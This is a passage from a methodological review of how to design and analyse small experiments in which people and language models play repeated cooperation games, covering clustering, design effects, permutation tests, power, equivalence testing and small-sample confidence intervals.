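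A longer record shows older defections, and two copies of a model that both react to them may prolong the breakdown in cooperation. Liu and colleagues suggest this feedback effect, but their matches between copies cannot isolate it, so they also gave fine-tuned and aligned models the same saved records from the public goods game. With a 99% chance of another round stated in the prompt, showing the record lowered contributions by 16 points for fine-tuned models and 22 for aligned ones. In a stated final round, the reductions were 16 and 12 points. The apparent reversal in which group reacted more is uncertain, because the interval for the change in the gap between them includes zero.

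Repeating a game can also change which version of a model looks more cooperative. In the volunteer's dilemma, aligned models volunteered 2.7 points more often than fine-tuned ones in a single decision, but 7.3 points less often in repeated play with the longer record. The difference shifted toward the fine-tuned models in all seven families.

The format of the record seems to matter less than its length. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, presenting the record as a narrative instead of a table lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation by 6.2 points and had no significant effect on the other three models. Researchers can check both effects by rerunning a few conditions with a short record, a full one and a second format. The effect of length may be smaller in a ten-round match than over 200 rounds, because the record never exceeds nine rounds.

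### Reasoning, sampling and versions

Some models write out long reasoning before they answer, which may change how they play. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds of a public goods game in early 2025. Each player received 20 tokens per round and could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. The prompt included no goal. Each player would have earned 52 tokens a round if everyone had cooperated fully, and 40 if everyone had free-ridden.

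| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 37.0 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate. The gap between Llama and o1-mini is large, but those models also differ in other ways, including their developers and training data. Only the three o3-mini rows keep the model the same, and in those rows contributions rise with reasoning effort. Payoffs, however, fall below what the players would have earned if nobody had contributed, perhaps partly because players punish more relative to how much they reward. The high-effort row comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence either way.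 To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers could switch it on and off, or vary its effort, within one model over many runs.

Sampling settings can change a rate without any change in what the model considers more likely. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's answers are. If a model answers with one of two letters and would cooperate with probability p at a temperature of 1, then at temperature τ it cooperates with probability

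p^(1/τ) / (p^(1/τ) + (1 − p)^(1/τ)).

A rate of 60% at temperature 1 becomes 64% at 0.7 and 79% at 0.3. Long and Teplica used 1.0, Liu and colleagues 0.7, and Ye and colleagues 0.3 as their standard setting. When a model reasons before choosing, temperature affects every word of the reasoning, and the formula behind these figures no longer predicts the rate. Researchers then have to repeat the matches at several temperatures.

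The software that reads the answers can also change the measured rates. Ye and colleagues count a reply as defection if the program can't interpret it after one retry, and Han and colleagues do so after two retries. A model that often phrases its answers badly would therefore look selfish. Han and colleagues guard against this by requiring that such replies make up at most 2% of each collection run. Reporting the share of uninterpretable replies for each model is enough to expose the problem.

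Companies can also update a model during a study without changing its public name. If model A's matches are in March and model B's are in May, updates or changes in who takes part could affect the comparison. Researchers can record the exact version, alternate between models within each session, and send the same test prompts at the beginning and end of the study. A shift in the answers to those prompts would indicate a change in the model or its settings.

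### From near-total defection to 95% cooperation

Together, these influences can produce results that seem contradictory. In the basic games of *CoopEval*, most models defected almost all the time, while Chen and colleagues found 95.4% cooperation among copies of GPT-5.5 in groups without persistent defectors. The two designs differ in at least four ways.

| Feature | *CoopEval*, basic games | Chen and colleagues |
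|---|---|---|
| Rounds | One | Five, with a memory of earlier rounds |
| Opponents | A mix of six models | Copies of the same model |
| Payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma | 3, 2, 1 and 0 | 5, 3, 1 and 0 |
| Role in the prompt | Maximise own points | An individual persona |

Repetition is probably a large part of the explanation. Repeated play sharply raised the models' average payoff in *CoopEval* itself. Models may also cooperate more when they play copies of themselves, because a model that starts by cooperating meets others that do the same. The personas could also matter, since one ordinary player in the experiment by Chen and colleagues justified its first move by its moderate tendency to help others. The payoffs are an unlikely cause, because defecting on a cooperator earned two thirds more than cooperating with one in the five-round game, but only half more in *CoopEval*.

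The model still matters, because GLM-4.7 cooperated only 77.9% of the time under the same conditions as GPT-5.5. To measure each feature's contribution, researchers could start with GPT-5.5 in a single round against mixed opponents and change one feature at a time until they reach the five-round design. That takes five experiments, but the measured contributions may depend on the order of the changes. For example, a helpful persona might matter more once players can reward each other in later rounds. Testing every combination of the four features would take sixteen experiments.

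## How many independent observations does a small study contain?

In the invented study of twelve people, each model plays 60 rounds. Both sides cooperate in 60% of the rounds with model A and in 40% of those with model B. A standard test for two proportions gives p = 0.03, which most researchers would call significant. But the test treats all 120 rounds as independent, when they come from only twelve people. If someone cooperates with model A ten times in a row, those rounds count as ten observations, even though the last nine may have followed from the first.

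The unit of analysis is whatever a study counts as one observation. Rounds are usually a poor choice because players respond to earlier rounds, and a pair that cooperated in round 4 will probably cooperate in round 5. Matches played by the same person are also correlated, since some people are more cooperative than others no matter who they play against. In a public goods game, contributions within a group are correlated because all the players see the same results, and one free-rider can lead everyone to contribute less.

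Even people who never meet can influence each other. Someone who was exploited in one match may defect against a new partner in the next, and that partner may carry the experience into a third match. Experimenters then have to count everyone who could be linked this way as one observation. Experiments with models as opponents can have a statistical advantage. If the researchers reset the model before every match, as Anwar and Georgalos did, it cannot pass anything on from one person to the next, so each person can count as a separate observation.

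### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, such as matches. At ρ = 0, two rounds from the same match are no more alike than two rounds from different matches. At ρ = 1, all rounds in a match have the same outcome. If every cluster contains m observations, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of observations / design effect.

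The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average. In a cluster of m observations, each observation shares some of its variation with the other m − 1, and averaging over the cluster does not cancel out this shared part.

With ten rounds per match and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 60 rounds per model are then equivalent to about 11 independent rounds, and p rises from 0.03 to 0.35. The value of 0.5 is an assumption, so the next table shows results for other values of ρ.

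| Assumed intraclass correlation (invented data) | Effective observations per model | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.03 |
| 0.03 | 47 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 21 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.49 |

The difference stops being significant when the correlation between rounds in the same match reaches 0.03, so relying on the first p-value requires assuming that those rounds are almost unrelated.

Longer matches do little to increase the effective sample size. A match can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent observations, however many rounds it has, so if ρ is 0.5 the limit is two. Extending the invented matches from ten rounds to a hundred would raise the effective sample size per model from 10.9 to 11.9, assuming that ρ stayed the same. Adding one person per model instead would raise it by almost twice as much.

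Published values from repeated games are hard to find, but two experiments of other kinds give some guidance. In *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), people chatted with a language model five times and rated how masculine or feminine it seemed each time. The correlation between one person's ratings was 0.011 in a pilot with 53 people. Fadaei and colleagues assumed 0.20 when they planned the main study, in case the pilot had underestimated the correlation. At 0.011, the pilot's 265 ratings carry as much information as 254 independent ones, and at 0.20 they carry as much as 147.

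Those ratings are probably less correlated than moves in a game, where a player's next move depends on the last one. Each chat started afresh, with a randomly chosen instruction about how the model should come across.

The other experiment is closer to a repeated game. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 20 people chose between two roads in each of 40 rounds. The more players took a road, the longer the journey. Some people usually chose the road that had been less crowded in the previous round, and others usually avoided it. This tendency varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.25 in groups that received figures on travel times and 0.27 in groups that received a tip and a warning. If everyone had chosen independently with the same probability, the standard deviation would have been 0.09.

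The design effect for a person's rounds is the ratio of the observed variance to the expected variance, which is about 7.7 in one condition and 9 in the other. With roughly 31 usable rounds per person, this implies an intraclass correlation between 0.2 and 0.3. The estimate is rough because it uses rounded figures and doesn't account for the history that people in the same group shared. In the invented study, a correlation of that size would give a p-value of about 0.2.

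Mutual cooperation could well be more strongly correlated than road choices, because it depends on two players who react to each other. Researchers who run repeated games could settle this by reporting the intraclass correlation with their results.

### Comparing whole matches

Researchers can avoid assuming a correlation by reducing each match to one number. The next table does this for the invented study. The match figures are also invented and add up to the earlier totals of 36 and 24.

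| Rounds of mutual cooperation in each ten-round match (invented data) | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: 10, 10, 10, 2, 2, 2 | 36 | 6 |
| Model B: 10, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 24 | 4 |

The intraclass correlation in these data is 0.53, close to the value assumed above. In most matches, cooperation either lasted throughout or broke down early, and model A's lead depends on a couple of matches.

A permutation test measures how easily chance could have produced such a lead. If the choice of model made no difference to any match, the twelve results would have been the same whichever model each person had faced, and only the labels would differ. There are 924 ways to label six of the twelve matches "A" and the other six "B". In 504 of these, the averages differ by at least 2 rounds in either direction, so p = 504/924 = 0.55. This is higher than the 0.35 from the design effect mainly because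 many of the 924 labelings give a difference exactly as large as the real one.

The number of allocations also limits how small p can be. If all six matches with model A had been more cooperative than all six with model B, only the actual allocation and its mirror image would produce a difference that large, giving p = 2/924, or about 0.002. With four matches per model, the minimum is 0.03. With three, there are only 20 allocations, so a two-sided p cannot be below 0.1, however differently the models behave.

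A permutation test should shuffle whatever the experimenters randomised. If they assigned each person to a model separately, they can shuffle people. If everyone who came on Monday played model A and everyone who came on Tuesday played model B, there are only two allocations, and p is always 1.

### 240 people, 24 rooms, eight blocks

In September 2026, Ezaki and colleagues ran a further experiment in which they chose their units with unusual care. It had 240 people and 240 seats played by copies of GPT-5.4 mini. Each of the two roads took 20 + 80n/N minutes when n of the N players used it, so the average journey was shortest, at 60 minutes, when the players split evenly. Before each round, all players read a tip naming the road that had been less crowded, with a warning that many others might switch to it. The copies of GPT-5.4 mini almost always avoided that road.

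Each room had 20 seats, of which the model played 5, 10 or 15. Each of the eight blocks contained one room of each kind. The main outcome was imbalance, the average distance between a road's share of the players and one half. Imbalance averaged 0.07 in rooms with 5 model players, 0.09 with 10 and 0.26 with 15.

The people in this experiment had 9,360 decisions to make, but imbalance is a property of a room rather than a person. The researchers calculated one number per block, half the difference in imbalance between the room with 15 model players and the room with 5. All eight numbers were positive. If the mix of players made no difference, each number would be as likely to be negative as positive, and all 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs would be equally likely, so the one-sided p-value is 1/256, or 0.004.

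This calculation assumes that the eight blocks are independent, but some of them shared recruitment periods. When Ezaki and colleagues treated such blocks as one unit, they were left with either four or two independent groups. The smallest possible p-value was 0.0625 with four groups and 0.25 with two. The data supported the hypothesis as strongly as they could in every version, but the p-value ranged from 0.004 to 0.25 because of a judgement about which blocks to count as separate.

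The conclusion here doesn't depend much on that judgement. Every room with 15 model players had an imbalance of at least 0.24, and no room with 5 exceeded 0.09. If the 15 model players all take the same road, imbalance cannot fall below 0.25 whatever the five people do. This arithmetic and the lack of overlap between the two kinds of room are better evidence than any of the p-values.

In an earlier part of the study, another 240 people played in twelve rooms with no model players, and the result is much less certain. Six rooms received the tip and warning, and six received only the previous day's travel times. Imbalance averaged 0.09 under both messages, but Ezaki and colleagues caution that twelve rooms are too few to establish that the messages have the same effect.

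### Mixed models and cluster-robust errors

Many studies keep every round in the analysis and adjust for clustering with a statistical model. Jiang and colleagues used a mixed model, which estimates how much baselines vary between clusters. Cluster-robust standard errors leave the estimated difference unchanged but base its uncertainty on how far whole clusters deviate from the average. Anthropic used them in Project Deal, with each person as a cluster.

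Both methods estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters in the study, so they become unreliable when there are few clusters. A mixed model may wrongly estimate this variation as zero and then treat the rounds as independent. With twelve ten-round matches and a true intraclass correlation of 0.05, this would happen roughly a quarter of the time.

The simplest cluster-robust standard errors are too small when there are few clusters. For a comparison of two conditions with G clusters each, the formula divides the squared deviations by G², whereas an unbiased estimate of the variance would divide by G(G − 1). With three clusters per condition, this makes the standard error 18% too small. Researchers often make the problem worse by using the large-sample cut-off of 1.96 standard errors, although the correct cut-off with three clusters per condition is 2.78. If the cluster averages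 are normally distributed, the two errors together raise the false positive rate from the intended 5% to about 18% with three clusters per condition, and to about 10% with six.

In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) advises against conventional cluster-robust standard errors when there are few clusters. The alternatives are bias-corrected versions or further analyses that check how much the result depends on the method. Lin also recommends averaging within clusters if the claim is about clusters, and always reporting the number of clusters and how strongly observations within them correlate.

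### Many players, three runs

Simulations with language models can produce thousands of decisions from few independent games. Hu and colleagues ran a public goods experiment with 36 combinations of model, number of players that always contributed, visibility of contributions and stated length of the game. They ran each combination three times, which gave 108 sessions of ten players. Of these players, 972 were LLMs and the rest were programmed to contribute everything.

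No permutation test between two of these combinations could reach p < 0.1. Comparisons that pool many combinations are much stronger. For example, the researchers could compare 36 sessions without any always-contributing players to 36 sessions with two. But only six sessions support their finding that GPT-4.1 contributed more than it expected others to contribute when contributions were public and two players always contributed everything.

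Hu and colleagues used a mixed model with a separate intercept for each session, but their main result is about change over time. Contributions fell by about 3 percentage points a round in the baseline condition, and having one player who always contributed nearly cancelled this decline. Separate intercepts let sessions start at different levels, but the model still assumes that all sessions under the same conditions share one trend. If some sessions drift up and others down by chance, the model's standard error for the effect on the trend will be too small.

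Another of their tests does not account for sessions. To test whether always-contributing players changed how the models reasoned, the researchers measured how far each player's written reasoning shifted between the first and last rounds. They found no significant difference between the three groups, with F(2, 969) = 1.45 and p = 0.24. The 969 is the number of players minus the number of groups, so the test treats all 972 players as independent. With nine LLM players per session and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, they would provide only as much information as about 194 independent players. Correcting this would not make the difference significant, but it would weaken the conclusion that the models' reasoning stayed the same, because a real change is easier to miss with a smaller effective sample.

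The LLM players in a session may also not have been independent, because they all used the same model and began with the same rules and wealth. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all randomness. Ten players may therefore have given nearly identical answers in the first round, and the three runs may have been nearly identical too.

### What repeated calls can establish

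If three runs of a model agree almost perfectly, they show quite precisely what that model does with that prompt, but not what it would do with a different prompt or what another model would do. This distinction settles much of the disagreement about whether repeated calls to a model are independent observations.

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives the example of a researcher who collects 1,000 answers from one model and analyses them as if 1,000 people had answered. The confidence intervals will be far too narrow, because the answers all come from the same model.

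Researchers also have good reason to treat the calls as independent. If they send the same prompt 1,000 times, with no memory between calls, no answer can influence another. The calls are like 1,000 rolls of a single die, which provide independent evidence about that die but no evidence about how other dice would roll.

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums of money, running each model 30 times per condition in the main experiments. They treated the runs as independent, but stated that their confidence intervals apply only to each model version under their prompts and settings. They based any broader conclusions on whether the results recurred across models and tasks. Running the models for both of their studies cost about $70, so they could easily have paid for many more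 runs and obtained much smaller p-values.

Calls stop being independent when one answer becomes part of the next prompt. Marks and Vollberg had two models rate each sum of money separately, then repeated the task with the model's previous ratings in the prompt. Runs of the same model gave similar results when the sums were rated separately, but diverged when the prompt included earlier ratings. In some of these runs, the ratings rose in proportion to the money, while in others even small sums received nearly the highest rating. Calls within a match of a repeated game are also correlated, because each prompt includes the earlier moves. Separate matches against a scripted partner are independent as long as the prompt and model stay the same.

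The design effect also limits how much a researcher can learn by repeating one wording. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model cooperates across all reasonable wordings of a game, and answers to the same wording have an intraclass correlation of 0.04. A thousand calls with one wording are then worth only 24 independent observations, and even a million would be worth no more than 25. If the researcher spread the thousand calls evenly over 20 wordings, they would be worth about 340.

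The true correlation may be much higher, because changes in wording and format can have very large effects, as they did in the experiments by Ye and colleagues. Lin cites studies in which trivial format changes shifted a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

Researchers can repeat an experiment at several levels, and each supports a different claim. Ezaki and colleagues tested all of them in simulations without people. In the main simulation, 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between the two roads. They split fairly evenly when given only the tip. When the researchers added the warning, about 96% chose the same road and stayed on it, and the average journey time rose from 64 to 95 minutes.

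| What researchers vary | Claim that consistent results support | What happened in the road simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | This version behaves this way with this prompt | The players stayed on one road in all ten runs with the warning |
| The prompt | This version behaves this way across similar wordings | One rewording of the warning had the same result, another had a weaker one |
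| The model version | The behaviour persists across the versions tested | GPT-6 Luna, with its default settings, crowded onto one road even without the warning |
| The model family | Models from several developers behave this way in this game | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the named road more after the warning, but never settled on one road |

The main simulation had ten pairs of runs, one with the warning and one without, and the warning had the expected effect in all ten (p = 0.004). That p-value applies only to the first row. The claim that language models in general avoid a road named in such a warning has only three independent observations, one per model family, and a two-sided sign test with three results in the same direction gives p = 0.25. The effect also varied widely, from 30 extra minutes with GPT-5.4 mini to about 5 with Gemini and 3 with Claude.

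Counting models instead of model families can overstate the evidence, just as counting rounds can. Marks and Vollberg found that eight of the nine models in their main experiment rated gains more intensely than equal losses. If the nine were independent, a sign test would give p = 0.04. But three came from OpenAI and two from Meta, and models from one developer may share training data and methods. Researchers also choose models because they are popular or available, so even a long list is not a random sample of language models.

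Lin's workflow suggests running each prompt between 5 and 100 times in its tests of a model, or until the confidence interval is as narrow as the researcher needs. After that, it is more useful to test new wordings or other models than to repeat the same prompt. The invented study uses a single prompt for models A and B, so even with 600 people per model, it could establish a difference between them only under that prompt.

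## What can a handful of participants show about a model?

Even if model A in the invented study had exploited no one in its six matches, it could still be a model that exploits its partners often. Suppose it exploits its partner at least once in a share π of all matches, and the matches are independent. The probability that n matches are all free of exploitation is then (1 − π)^n. For π = 30% and six matches, this is 12%.

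To find an upper limit for π, we look for the value at which a clean record would have only a small probability α:

(1 − π)^n = α, so π = 1 − α^(1/n).

With α at 5%, this is the one-sided 95% upper limit.

| Matches, none with an exploit event | Upper limit on the true share of matches with one |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. They also use the formula to plan trials. Suppose a cancer drug causes hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with that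 treatment is below 31%.

A common shortcut for the 95% limit is 3/n, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples above 30. With six matches, it would give 50% instead of 39%. The same guide recommends that when no events were found, readers check how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked. In a game, a match in which the person always defects adds no evidence because the model has no opportunity to exploit anyone. Matches without a known last round cannot reveal a model that defects only at the end.

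Counting the 60 rounds instead of the six matches would lower the limit to 5%, but this treats rounds of the same match as independent.

### How large a difference can twelve people reveal?

Power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when a difference of a given size really exists. For the invented study, it depends on how much the mutual-cooperation rate varies between matches. At a rate near 50%, a single round has a variance of 0.25. If the intraclass correlation is 0.5, the design effect for ten rounds is 5.5, and the average of a match has a variance of 0.25 × 5.5/10 = 0.1375. The standard error of the difference between two models with six matches each is then

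√(2 × 0.1375/6) = 0.214, or about 21 percentage points.

A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 42 points here. The true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors, or 60 points, to have an 80% chance of passing that threshold.

| True difference (points) | Power with six matches per model | Average size of a significant estimate (points) | Matches per model for 80% power |
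|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 51 | 599 |
| 20 | 15% | 53 | 54 |
| 40 | 46% | 58 | 14 |
| 60 | 80% | 67 | 6 |

If the true difference is 20 points, the study will fail to detect it about 85% of the time. When it finds a significant difference, the estimate will be at least 42 points, more than twice the true value. These figures rely on a normal approximation, which is rough for six matches, but more exact methods would not change the overall conclusion.

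*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines the exaggeration ratio as the average factor by which significant results overstate the true effect. In the invented study, the ratio is 2.65 if the true difference is 20 points. The paper also calculates how often a significant result has the wrong sign. In the invented study, this would happen about 1% of the time if the true difference were 20 points and 21% if it were 6 points, roughly the effect of the opponent's label in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues.

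Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people, in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. This 8-point difference was significant (p = 0.015), but other research on births usually finds differences of about 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and overstate the effect eightfold on average. A study with thousands of participants can therefore have the same problem as one with twelve if the effect is small enough.

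Low power is common outside psychology too. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates a median power of 13% for a set of randomised trials, with an exaggeration ratio of about 2.9. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes the same problem in comparisons of language-processing systems, where exaggeration is greater when test sets are smaller and the systems are more alike.

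The assumed true difference should come from evidence outside the study. If researchers calculated the invented study's power from its own significant estimate of 53 points, they would get about 70% instead of 15%, and the study would look adequate because its result was exaggerated. Outside evidence is scarce for people playing against two different language models, so researchers can calculate the power for several plausible differences, as in the table.

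*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these calculations help neither to design studies nor to interpret results, and that researchers should instead test whether an effect exceeds a minimum size. This avoids having to guess the true difference, but a small study's estimate would still be imprecise. If the minimum were 10 points, the invented difference of 20 points would exceed it by only half a standard error.

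### Why a non-significant result does not show equality

The invented difference of 20 points is not significant, since its 95% interval runs from −22 to 62 points. The two models could be identical, but model A could also lead to far more cooperation, so it would be misleading to report that "the models did not differ".

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe this as one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. No test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter. The usual method, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for psychologists, has three steps:

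1. Before collecting data, choose a margin, which is the largest difference that would be unimportant in practice.
2. Test whether the data rule out a difference above the upper margin, and whether they rule out one below the lower margin.
3. Conclude that the two conditions are equivalent only if both tests are significant.

At the 5% level, this is the same as Bin Tareaf's rule that the whole 90% interval must lie within the margins.

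With six matches per model, the 90% interval extends 35 points to either side of the estimated difference between models. The study therefore could not show that two models are equivalent within 10 points, or even within 30, if their observed averages were the same. Showing equivalence within 10 points would require at least 75 matches per model if the observed difference happened to be zero. To have an 80% chance of showing it when the models are truly identical, researchers would need about 236 matches per model, which takes more than four times as many people as detecting a 20-point difference.

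The margin is a judgement, and Tomek and colleagues advise researchers to justify it openly. In one of their examples, a drug weakens muscles, and earlier work suggests that acidity would have to change by 0.3 units to cause the weakness. A margin of 0.1 is then strict enough to rule out acidity as a sufficient explanation. In a game experiment, the margin could be the smallest loss in human earnings that would make someone choose a different model.

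### How many measures did the researchers test?

The invented study offers at least eight measures of cooperation, defection and exploitation, before counting payoffs. If the models were identical and a researcher ran k independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.95^k.

If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 34% for eight independent tests and 64% for twenty. The eight measures here are not independent because they come from the same four outcome counts, so the actual risk is between 5% and 34%. It grows if the researchers also try different rounds, subgroups or rules for excluding participants. Readers cannot judge the risk if the report leaves out the unsuccessful attempts.

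Lin recommends deciding in advance which comparison, or few comparisons, will count as confirmatory. If there is more than one, researchers can use the Holm procedure, which keeps the chance of any false positive among them at 5% or less. They order the k p-values from smallest to largest, compare the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, and stop at the first that exceeds its threshold.

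For a longer list of exploratory tests, Lin suggests controlling the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. If the list is open-ended, researchers should report intervals and make no claims of significance. In either case, they should disclose every comparison they tried, including prompts they abandoned during development.

Correcting for multiple comparisons lowers the already limited power of a small study. Testing each of eight measures at 0.05/8 instead of 0.05 would reduce the power to detect a 20-point difference from 15% to about 4%. Researchers with twelve participants are better off choosing one main measure and reporting the rest descriptively.

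### Intervals for very small samples

The most common formula for the confidence interval of a share p from n observations is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard formula for a share's confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the formula fails when there are few observations. If an event never occurs, the observed share is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if there were no uncertainty. If it occurs once or twice, the interval can include negative shares.

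They tested several methods on 80,000 simulated datasets with 3, 10, 30 or 100 observations. Even with 100 observations, the standard formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Two alternatives, the Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval, did well at every size. The Wilson interval uses a corrected formula that never leaves the range from 0 to 1. The Bayesian interval uses the data to update a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data.

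A uniform prior treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After S events in n observations, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), from the Beta family of distributions over values between 0 and 1. The next table applies the three methods to six matches.

| Matches with an exploit event | Standard formula | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 39% | 0.4% to 41% |
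| 1 of 6 | −13% to 46% | 3% to 56% | 4% to 58% |
| 3 of 6 | 10% to 90% | 19% to 81% | 18% to 82% |

The uniform prior has the same effect as adding two imaginary matches, one with an exploit event and one without. These make up a quarter of the total here, though they would hardly matter in a study of 600 matches. A researcher who expected exploitation in about 10% of matches could use the prior Beta(1, 9), which is equivalent to ten imaginary matches. After six matches without an exploit event, the upper end of the interval would then be 22% instead of 41%. Much of that difference would come from the researcher's expectation, so a reader who did not share it would have no reason to accept the narrower interval.

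Bowyer and colleagues prefer the uniform prior for this reason. In their main simulations, they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution, which guarantees that Bayesian intervals are right on average, so they repeated the simulations with true rates from other distributions. The Bayesian intervals then erred on the side of caution in small samples, where they were too wide, and improved with more data.

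The Bayesian method can also give the probability that one model has a higher rate than another. In the invented study, both sides cooperated in all ten rounds in three of six matches with model A and one of six with model B. With uniform priors, the probability that A has the higher rate is 87%. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p = 0.55 for the same data.

The two figures measure different things, and the 87% depends on independent uniform priors, which imply a 64% chance, before any data, that the models' rates differ by more than 20 percentage points. Someone who expected the models to be similar would choose different priors and get a result closer to 50%. The 87% also includes differences too small to matter.

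For clustered data, such as rounds within matches, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that estimates the clustering together with the overall rate had the correct coverage at every sample size. Six matches provide little information about the clustering, so the result also depends partly on the prior for the clustering. Reducing each match to one number avoids this complication.

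### Twelve people and seven werewolf players

*Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) shows how these limits apply to real data from the party game Werewolf. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, and the other six are the good team. Each night, the werewolves kill another player. During the day, everyone discusses who the werewolves might be and votes to eliminate a suspect. The good team wins if it eliminates both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they are at least as numerous as the remaining good players.

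The researchers first gave models a questionnaire that placed them on a scale from compliant (0) to persuasive (100). In games between models, the werewolves won most often when the more compliant models played them. Twenty people then took a version of the questionnaire. The researchers kept the twelve who scored at least 35 and finished in roughly 12 to 23 minutes, and had them play with seven models at a time.

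| Team | Wins with one human member | 95% Wilson interval | Wins in the comparison games between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good team | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% | 18 of 20 |
| Werewolves | 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% | 9 of 20 |

The study shows that people can complete the game through the web interface and that a team with a human werewolf can defeat a group of language models. The eight wins also make it unlikely that such teams almost always lose.

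The researchers also describe the outcomes as directionally consistent with the games between models. But the werewolves won four fifths of the games with a human and fewer than half of the comparison games, while the good team did worse with a human than without one. Neither difference is significant in Fisher's exact test (p = 0.12 and p = 0.30), so the results are compatible with a similar pattern, a different one or none. These p-values are also too low, because the test treats the games as independent, and some of the twelve participants must have played more than one of the twenty games.

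The human games also cannot show that being compliant helps werewolves. That would require comparing compliant and persuasive people in the same role. The minimum score of 35 excluded the most compliant people, who would have been the most informative. People may have done well as werewolves for other reasons, such as experience with the game or a writing style that was hard for the models to judge.

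### Which claims need the most evidence?

The table below orders six kinds of claim by how much evidence they need, from least to most. The numbers assume an intraclass correlation of 0.5, as before.

| Claim | What would support it | Are six matches per model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour can occur | One properly recorded case | Yes |
| A procedure works | Matches without misunderstandings or software faults | Yes, for common faults |
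| A very large effect exists | A true difference of about 60 points and random assignment | Usually, though its size stays uncertain |
| A rate has a given value | About 53 matches for a margin of 10 points | No, the margin is about 30 points |
| Two models differ | 54 matches per model if the true difference is 20 points | Only if the difference is very large |
| A model is prone to exploiting people, or people are safe from exploitation by it | Many people, prompts and situations | No |

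A single case is enough to show that something is possible, if it really happened. Researchers should check the full record of the match, because the recorded move may be wrong. For example, Qwen3-30B was recorded as catching five fish after reasoning that it should catch none, which could have been such an error. Six matches are also too few to estimate frequency precisely. With one exploit event in six matches, the Wilson interval runs from 3% to 56%.

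Small pilots are well suited to testing procedures. A fault that affects 30% of matches has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in twelve matches, but a fault that affects 5% has less than a 50% chance.

Very large effects are easier to detect, but even a 60-point difference could come from a confound, such as recruiting each model's players at a different university.

Claims that a model is generally exploitative or safe are the hardest to support, because they extend to people and situations outside the study. Even 299 matches without exploitation would put an upper bound of 1% on the rate of exploitation only for the same prompt, payoffs and kind of participant. A claim about language models in general would also require testing many models. Lin advises researchers who test fewer than about five to treat the results as a description of those models.

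### Getting more from few people

If each of the twelve people plays both models, the number of matches doubles and everyone serves as their own comparison. With N people, the standard error of the difference becomes

√(2 × 0.1375 × (1 − r)/N),

where r is the correlation between the results of one person's two matches. If r is zero, the study can detect a difference of 42 points with 80% power, instead of 60. If r is 0.5, it can detect 30 points, and a study of a 20-point difference would need 27 people instead of 108. As Bowyer and colleagues point out for tests in which two models answer the same questions, pairing helps only if the results are positively correlated. A negative correlation makes the comparison less precise. That could happen here if people who had a bad experience with one model treated the next one especially well. Experience from one match can also bias the comparison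 itself, even when the order is random.

When models act as delegates, researchers can run parallel copies of the same market with different models, as Anthropic did in Project Deal. People give their instructions only once, so they can't learn between matches, but more copies cannot replace more people. If half the variance in one model's advantage over another came from differences between people, running a hundred pairs of markets instead of one would reduce the uncertainty only about as much as doubling the number of participants. The method also doesn't work when people make the moves themselves, because they would remember the earlier match.

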